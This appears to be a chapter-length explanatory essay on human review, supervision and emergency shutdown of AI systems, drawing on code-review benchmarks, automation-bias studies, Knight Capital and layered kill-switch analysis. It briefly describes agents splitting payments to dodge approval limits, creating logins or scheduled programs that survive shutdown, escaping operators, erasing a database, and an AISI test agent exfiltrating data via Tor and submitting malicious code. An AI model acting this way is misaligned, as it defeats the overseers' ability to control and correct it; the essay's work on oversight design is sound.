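*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 changes to open-source Python projects. Each change had introduced a bug that was later reported and fixed. The best systems identified the bug in about a third of cases. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments could easily have overestimated how many bugs it would catch.

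Finding a third of these bugs is more impressive than it sounds, because whatever review the projects carried out had missed them. The figure is therefore a rough guide to what AI might add to existing checks. However, the researchers had used a model to remove bugs it considered impossible to detect from the code alone, which probably made the test easier. Other models judged the answers and differed on the exact scores.

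Zhang and colleagues asked instead whether AI tools raise the same issues as human reviewers. They turned 234 human comments into tests, had a coding agent revise the code using each tool's comments, and checked whether the result passed. The four tools succeeded on 20.1% to 32.1% of the tests. At least one tool succeeded on 41.5%, but that figure would have been about 69% if the tools' misses had been independent. The tools therefore tended to miss the same issues, as the formula for correlated misses predicts. Some of this overlap may come from the tests, since most inspected the text of the code and a few required one particular fix.

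AI reviewers did much worse on the instruction files. Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents the full project to review, and the agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,962 concerns from earlier reviews. They tended to miss problems that can only be spotted by knowing what the project needs, such as outdated or unnecessary instructions. The researchers did not measure how many of the same concerns a second person would have raised. Human reviewers of Nature-family papers seldom made the same criticisms as each other, so low overlap doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is bad.

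A reviewer also takes up people's time when it raises points that nobody needs. In the 300 open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, AI agents made 88,011 code suggestions and people made 25,673. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of those from people, which is about 14,500 from each group. They did not adopt the other 73,000 or so from agents and 11,000 or so from people.

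Many of the AI suggestions that developers rejected or ignored were not false alarms. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of them from conversations in which somebody had replied, and found that 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem another way. About 85% of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment, so developers may never have considered some of the suggestions.

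### More work than people can review

Companies are using AI review partly because AI-written code has given people more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged into the shared code. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

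The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes the company produced in early 2025, it later produced 310, and the table applies these shares to both numbers.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
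| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The middle row is harder to interpret because a person may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month, which suggests that people had little extra time for careful work.

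Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, or the earlier human reviews may have caught few serious problems. The measures are also too coarse to detect many security flaws or code that is becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that they saw no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They studied one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets.

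### What experts noticed in agents' research

Reviewing research can take even more time and knowledge, because no test can show whether a finding is worth having. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

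The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their judgement was poor. One was trying to detect when a model's input data had changed in character. It tried a few signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. The expert reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had already raised this objection and many of the others. But they mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of rethinking their approach. When one AI review tool was much more lenient than the rest, both agents gave its review too much weight. Good criticism is of little use if the author can't tell that it matters most, or can continue without fixing the problem.

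*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar result from AAAI-26, another AI conference, where 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful but only 13.8% changed their evaluation of a paper because of one. About half of the respondents thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues couldn't measure how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human reviewers were not impartial, since they knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Their knowledge of the subject made them unusually well qualified, but such detailed reviews take days, so the researchers could study only two papers.

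### Reviewing everything or sampling by risk

An organisation with limited time can review all its work quickly or select some of it for careful review. Suppose the refund shop issues 1,000 refunds a day, 20 of them wrong, and its clerks have ten hours for review. If they spend 36 seconds on every refund and catch 30% of the errors, they will find six. If they instead spend three minutes on each of 200 refunds, they might catch 90% of the errors in that group. But 200 refunds chosen at random would contain only about four errors, so the clerks would find three or four, fewer than if they reviewed everything quickly.

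Now suppose a program ranks the refunds by risk, and 14 of the 20 wrong ones are among the top 200. The clerks will find about 13 of them. In this example, selecting by risk is better than a quick look at everything as long as the program puts more than a third of the wrong refunds in the group the clerks review.

If clerks review only the refunds the program rates as high risk, they may never see a kind of fraud that is new to the program, because it may rate every example as low risk. The shop should therefore use some of its reviews, perhaps 20 a day, on refunds chosen at random from the low-risk group. With six wrong refunds among the other 800, these checks would find four or five in a month. That is too few to protect many customers, but enough to show the shop that its ranking is missing errors.

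The ranking should also account for possible harm, so that a second person approves every irreversible action with serious consequences, even if the agent is nearly always right. The size of a change is a poor guide to that harm, because a single new line in an agent's instruction file can do more damage than hundreds of lines of code that only one report uses.

The MASAI trial provides the best evidence here for directing review by risk, but at least one person still read every woman's mammogram, so it doesn't justify removing people altogether from low-risk cases. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, whether a change is reviewed tends to depend on how busy the reviewers are that day.

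An agent should not decide how risky its own work is. If it makes a mistake in the work, it may misjudge the risk for the same reason. It could also avoid review without anyone intending it to. If a shop requires a second approval for refunds over £500, an agent that pays £900 in two instalments of £450 will never trigger the rule. The shop should therefore apply the limit to the total refunded for each order.

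## Human supervisors and the power to override

A reviewer checks work at a point the organisation has chosen in advance, whereas a supervisor watching a running system must decide for herself when to step in. The system acts on its own, and she must spot a decision that is going wrong and override it by replacing, reversing or blocking it. This is harder than it sounds, and many organisations rely on it as their last safeguard.

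### Overriding in time

To override a decision, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to step in, and act before the harm occurs. Suppose the refund shop holds each payment for two minutes before sending it to the bank. The supervisor, who has other work to do, notices a suspicious payment after 40 seconds. She spends 50 seconds opening the order and comparing names, 10 seconds deciding and 15 seconds blocking the payment, which leaves five seconds to spare. If two suspicious payments arrive together, one will probably go out. Practice might make her a little faster, but holding payments for ten minutes would help much more, and few customers would notice the delay.

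Noticing a fault can be the hardest step, because automation can hide it as it grows. If a tank springs a slow leak, an automatic controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be out of control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes that kind of concealment, among other problems. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her short paper on industrial plants remains a standard reference in the study of supervision. She argued that automation often makes operators' jobs harder, because designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. Operators no longer do the routine work, but they still have to handle emergencies and watch the machine in between.

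An operator who only monitors an automated plant loses the practice that emergencies require. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may perform like a novice when she takes over, and by then the plant is already malfunctioning. She may also lack an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which is impossible for someone who has to take over within a minute.

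Attention fades even sooner. Experiments on vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators at some plants had to write down readings to stay alert, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

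Even alert and skilled operators may be unable to check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides better than they do. If it weighs more factors than they can, and faster, they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". The last irony she described was that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

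Recent evidence from medicine supports her point about skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced AI for other examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. Gaube and colleagues cite the study as a sign that AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. But the study wasn't randomised, so changes in the doctors' patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

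### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a supervisor overlooks a £900 refund for a £90 kettle because the fraud program did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine despite better evidence against it. The supervisor might block a genuine refund because the program flagged it, even though the returned kettle is on the shelf behind her.

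In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments the students knew to be reliable. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it more often than those who had only the instruments. They also often followed the aid's wrong instructions when the instruments contradicted them.

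Telling supervisors to distrust the machine could reduce errors of commission, but supervisors who distrust it too much will override correct decisions.

### How an override can do harm

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. A supervisor overrides 60 of the decisions, 20 of which were wrong. If she corrects every wrong decision she overrides, the results are as follows.

| | She leaves it alone | She overrides it |
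|---|---|---|
| System was right (950) | 910 stay right | 40 become wrong |
| System was wrong (50) | 30 stay wrong | 20 become right |

The number of right decisions is now 910 + 20 = 930, so accuracy has fallen from 95% to 93%. The supervisor does have skill, since a third of her overrides corrected an error, nearly seven times the rate expected by chance. If she had picked 60 decisions at random, only about three would have been wrong, and accuracy would have fallen to 89.6%. But overrides, like a model's revisions to its own answers, raise accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

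However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If a lost payment costs the shop £80 and a needless delay costs £2, as before, her overrides save £1,600 and cost £80. This assumes that they only hold payments until somebody checks them. Overrides need to be right much more often if they replace the system's decision with the supervisor's.

### Whether people override the right cases

Experiments suggest that people often choose badly between their own judgment and an AI's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall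 was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The review describes experiments in which one research team used the same set-up for different tasks.

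| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. If so, human oversight will contribute less to routine accuracy as AI systems improve. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

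Judges provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Some American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and the judge may disregard it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose cases to override no better than at random. It also reports that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

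The two groups of judges seem to have used different information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges. The comparison also rests partly on estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

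In the first randomised field trial of these scores, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing it did not significantly change their error rates. The judges may have been right to override it, since an analysis of the same trial found that the recommendations were needlessly harsh more often than the judges were. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found little sign of over-reliance in courts, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. Automation bias is therefore a risk when people work with machines, but it does not always occur.

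*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos, and found that people mostly stuck to their first opinion when an AI disagreed with them. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was correct.

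In these datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the rates above, people would end up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, compared with 13 if they had always ignored the AI and 21 if they had always followed it.

Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which the person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. By recombining recorded answers, they found that this tiebreaker method would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It would have needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. An organisation that mainly wants high average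 accuracy might choose the tiebreaker, while one that fears a rare and serious AI error might do better giving people the AI's advice.

People can also follow wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which the AI had low confidence and found that people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion often could not correct it, and reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

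*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports more encouraging results from people who answered quiz questions with help from AI teammates. They got slightly more than a third of the answers right alone and 81.7% with the AIs. Always using the best AI on the team for each question would have got them roughly three-quarters. Only 7.7% of their answers were ones that no AI had offered, so they contributed mainly by choosing well among the answers available. People can therefore be good at judging an AI's answers even when they are worse than it at the task. Recognising a correct answer may be easier than recalling it, and disagreement between two AIs is a useful warning.

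In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork for default judgments, which courts issue against someone who has not responded to a claim. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement. People who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

Much of this research is about whether a person and a machine together outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues treat doing so as the most demanding standard for oversight, above detecting errors or taking over when a system fails. But a supervisor who prevents one disaster a year may be worth having even if her other overrides slightly lower average performance.

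### Approving what an agent asks to do

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, since perfect reviewers would also accept 93% of requests if the other 7% were harmful. To judge how well users review requests, we would need to know how many of those they accept are harmful, and neither the acceptance rate nor the company's count of interruptions measures that. Anthropic did measure the automated approver it introduced as an alternative, which blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what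 the user had authorised. Without a comparable figure for people, we can't say whether a typical tired user does better or worse. Anthropic advises against using the approver in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. The user of an agent is also its overseer, so the person who wants the job finished has to keep stopping it to look for faults. The agent's plans, reasoning, tool calls and results often appear faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice at it and, Mitchell and colleagues argue, becomes worse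 at judging it.

They also describe how this could affect the agents. Developers may use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour summaries like that, even if no developer intends it. This resembles the reward hacking described earlier, except that here the error signal is flawed because people's attention fades.

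One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and requires the user to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from older kinds of automation, users' own accounts and people writing with chatbots. This evidence makes it plausible that people who oversee agents get worse at catching errors, but it doesn't measure how quickly that happens.

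### Oversight as a way of shifting blame

Some critics think human oversight often protects organisations more than it protects the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight for high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt consider this approach poorly suited to agents designed to work largely without people (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

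In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The car sounded no alarm until about 0.2 seconds before it hit her, which was too late for anyone to understand the danger and brake.

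The driver of the Uber test car had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

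The driver failed at her job, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, as research had shown since the 1950s. Punishing her did not fix the late alarm or the lack of a second operator. Elish's account therefore fits the case, as long as we don't take it to mean that the operator is always blameless.

Blame can also shift from the person to the machine. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright argues that the recommendation shields judges from blame if a released defendant later causes trouble. A judge might follow advice she doubts because overriding it would leave her solely responsible for the result.

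### When oversight can work

Green's criticism applies most strongly to organisations that appoint a supervisor and assume she will catch mistakes. Supervision can work, since the people reviewing default judgments caught most of the AI's errors. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, government agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee it.

Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, a supervisor must have the authority and skill to act, understand the situation, and have an intervention that would work in the time left. She must also be willing to use it, which is less likely if her employer rewards her for approving quickly. We can apply these conditions to the test car and turn them into questions for the refund shop.

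| Condition | Uber's safety driver | What the shop should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could take control at any time | Can the supervisor block a payment without a manager's consent? |
| Skill | Could drive | Does she still process some refunds herself? |
| Awareness | Poor: distracted, alone, and warned too late | Does she see the original order as well as the agent's summary? |
| Feasible intervention | Only if she was already watching the road | Does each payment wait longer than she needs to check it? |

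Failing to meet one condition can make the others ineffective. The driver, for example, had a working brake pedal and was allowed to press it. Adding supervisors doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

Training can improve skill and awareness if it includes practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do some of their work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest that users record their own opinion before seeing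 the agent's. This should make users less likely to accept whatever the agent proposes, although the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were slow to abandon a first opinion even when the AI was right.

Drills can also measure how well a supervisor is doing. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the supervisor catches. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If she catches six out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. The shop must make sure no planted payment can go out. It should also tell her afterwards which errors were planted, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. A supervisor who expects frequent tests may be more alert than one waiting for a rare real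 error, so her score in drills probably overstates the share of real errors she would catch.

Extra training can backfire too. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, any of which can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. For instance, a drill that always uses the same planted error may teach people to look for that error and overlook others. Records of who missed which errors can also be used to punish staff, which gives them a reason to block anything doubtful.

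If a supervisor still misses most planted errors after training, the shop should stop counting her as a safeguard against them. It could hold payments for longer, require approval from someone with time to check, or stop letting the agent make that kind of payment. Some failures happen too fast for any supervisor to stop. Bainbridge advised that a plant that can fail within seconds should have a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

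## How an emergency shutdown works

An emergency shutdown quickly halts a running system that is causing or threatening harm. It is usually the automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for plants that can fail within seconds. Unlike an override, which changes one decision, a shutdown stops the system from making any decisions, including good ones. Some machines can be shut down in a single simple act, as the common names "kill switch" and "pulling the plug" suggest, but very few AI services can.

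### Three ways to stop a machine

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action, such as hitting a red button or pulling a cord, be enough to stop the machine. The stop must take priority over everything else the machine is doing, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The standard treats the button as an addition to guards and other protection, since a button helps only if somebody reaches it in time.

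A related standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once, and the machine coasts to rest | A small conveyor belt |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | A heavy saw blade |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | A robot arm holding a part in mid-air |

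An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off, because a machine that still has power could move again if its controls are faulty. Cutting the power at once can also be dangerous. A heavy blade that depends on its motor for braking might then spin for minutes, and a crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet would drop its load.

The right kind of stop depends on the machine's safe state, in which it does no further harm. A lift is safe when it is stationary with its brakes on, so designers use springs that apply the brakes when the power fails. A train can stop safely almost anywhere except in a burning tunnel, but an aircraft has to land first. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems to "a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe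 state.

### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

Imagine a tank in which two chemicals react and give off heat. A pump feeds in one of them, a stirrer mixes them, and cold water around the tank carries the heat away. If an operator cuts all power, the pump, stirrer and cooling stop, but the chemicals already in the tank keep reacting. Suppose the tank is at 80°C and warms by 3°C a minute without cooling. It will reach 140°C in 20 minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, as most do. If the mixture breaks down into gas at that temperature, the tank may burst.

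The operator of a chemical reactor should stop the feed, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, release the pressure, and only then turn off the pumps. Designers decide in advance what each part will do if it loses power. For instance, one spring can push the feed valve shut while another pushes the cooling valve open.

When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically. This first step ended the chain reaction, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, at first about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. A later step, cooling the fuel, failed when a tsunami knocked out the power supply, and fuel melted in all three reactors.

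A shutdown can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. Suppose the refund agent first marks an order as refunded and then sends the money. If the shop halts it between those steps, the customer gets nothing, but the shop's records show a refund. A database avoids this problem by grouping steps into a transaction, in which either all of them take effect or none does. But no such transaction covers both the shop's database and the bank. An orderly shutdown would keep the agent from starting new refunds, let it finish or cancel those in progress, and then remove its access. But if the agent is sending money to a thief, the shop should cut off payments at once and repair its records later.

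### Stops that nobody has to order

A trip stops a system automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of safety instrumented systems, which halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. These systems usually have their own sensors and valves, because a broken sensor shared with the ordinary controls could both cause a problem and hide it.

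A watchdog timer detects when a program has stopped responding. It counts down from, say, ten seconds, and a healthy program keeps resetting it. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the watchdog restarts or stops the machine. But a program can do great harm while still resetting the timer on time. A watchdog would not have stopped the agent that erased PocketOS's database, because the agent was running normally and the only fault was in the action it chose.

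The same idea works better on an agent's permissions. If the agent's login to the payment system expires every 15 minutes unless a supervising program renews it, the agent loses access when that program fails or a clerk tells the program to stop renewing. The shop must make sure the agent cannot renew the login itself.

Circuit breakers in financial markets halt trading when prices fall sharply. In the United States, trading in shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index drops 7% below its previous close, and again if it drops 13%. If it drops 20%, trading ends for the day. The pauses at 7% and 13% do not apply late in the afternoon. The breakers tripped on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

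The refund shop could have a breaker too. If it normally pays out about £4,000 an hour, a program could suspend payments whenever the total for the past hour exceeds £8,000. This would stop an agent that pays everyone ten times over, but not one that sends the usual amounts to the wrong people.

### What delay costs

If a system does harm at a steady rate, the total before it stops is

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

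Suppose the refund agent misdirects £100 a minute. If the shop takes 20 minutes to notice, nine to decide what to do and one to revoke the agent's access, it loses £3,000. Revoking access instantly would save only £100, while noticing the problem in half the time would save £1,000.

Delay matters even more when the rate of harm is growing. If losses start at £100 a minute and the rate doubles every ten minutes, the shop loses about £10,100 in half an hour. Halving the delay to 15 minutes would cut the loss by almost three-quarters, to about £2,600.

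People can take a long time to stop a machine even when the danger is visible and the button is within reach. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and got his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

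### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. Knight's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the problem to a technician who had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, its programmers moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg afterward.

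When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill 212 customer orders again and again. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so noticing the problem took very little of that time. They could have known sooner, since an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, starting about an hour and a half before the opening. But Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

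Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

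An automatic trip could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second, so a trip linked to that limit would probably have acted within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

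The figure of $10 million a minute is an average, and the rate probably rose when the other seven servers began to malfunction. Stopping the orders did not put Knight in a fully safe state, because it still held billions of dollars of positions and the final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them.

### Stopping an AI service, level by level

Several organisations usually run different parts of an AI service, so no single button stops it. Feldgoise and colleagues describe levels where someone could intervene, from the chips and buildings to the software and connections through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner" with technical control, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. An intervention can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator might block one address or many, and a data centre operator might disconnect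 one chip or all of them.

The table applies this approach to the refund shop, assuming that its agent relies on a model running on the developer's servers.

| Action | Who controls it | What it stops | What it leaves running | Whom else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's logins and tools | The shop, its bank and other services | New payments and edits through those logins | The agent itself, and jobs it has passed to others | Customers waiting for refunds |
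| Block the shop's account | The model's developer | The shop's requests to the model | Programs the agent has already written and scheduled | Staff who use the same account |
| Cut network links | The shop's technicians or internet provider | Traffic to and from the agent's computer | Programs on that computer, and copies elsewhere | Everyone who shares the connection |
| Withdraw the model | The model's developer | Every agent that uses the developer's servers | Copies of the model in other hands | All the developer's customers |
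| Power down chips or a data centre | The data centre's operator | All computing on that equipment | Copies in other data centres | Unrelated businesses that rent the equipment |

Revoking logins is usually the best first step because it affects the fewest people. However, the shop must know about every login the agent has, including any the agent created for itself or passed to another agent. Blocking the account prevents the agent from using the model, so it can't choose new actions. But if the agent has already written a small program that issues refunds every night, that program will keep running because it doesn't need the model.

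Even a broad action, such as cutting the power to a data centre, can fail to stop an agent. Large online services often move work to another data centre automatically when one fails, so the agent may just move elsewhere unless the operator disables that mechanism first.

Withdrawing a model affects people who have nothing to do with the problem. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A withdrawal like this also halts customers' agents partway through their tasks, and the developer can't know whether each one is in a safe state.

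Whoever orders a stop has to match the action to the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident originates, what would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify that it worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer may only need to block the criminal's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once. The people under attack may not know whom to call. Hugging Face, for example, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 without knowing where it came from.

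Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took several emergency steps when one of its own tests went wrong. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and isolated the test environments. Later that day, they disabled access to the models for all users, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Because the alarm came from the network traffic, staff didn't have to rely on the agent's account of its own work.

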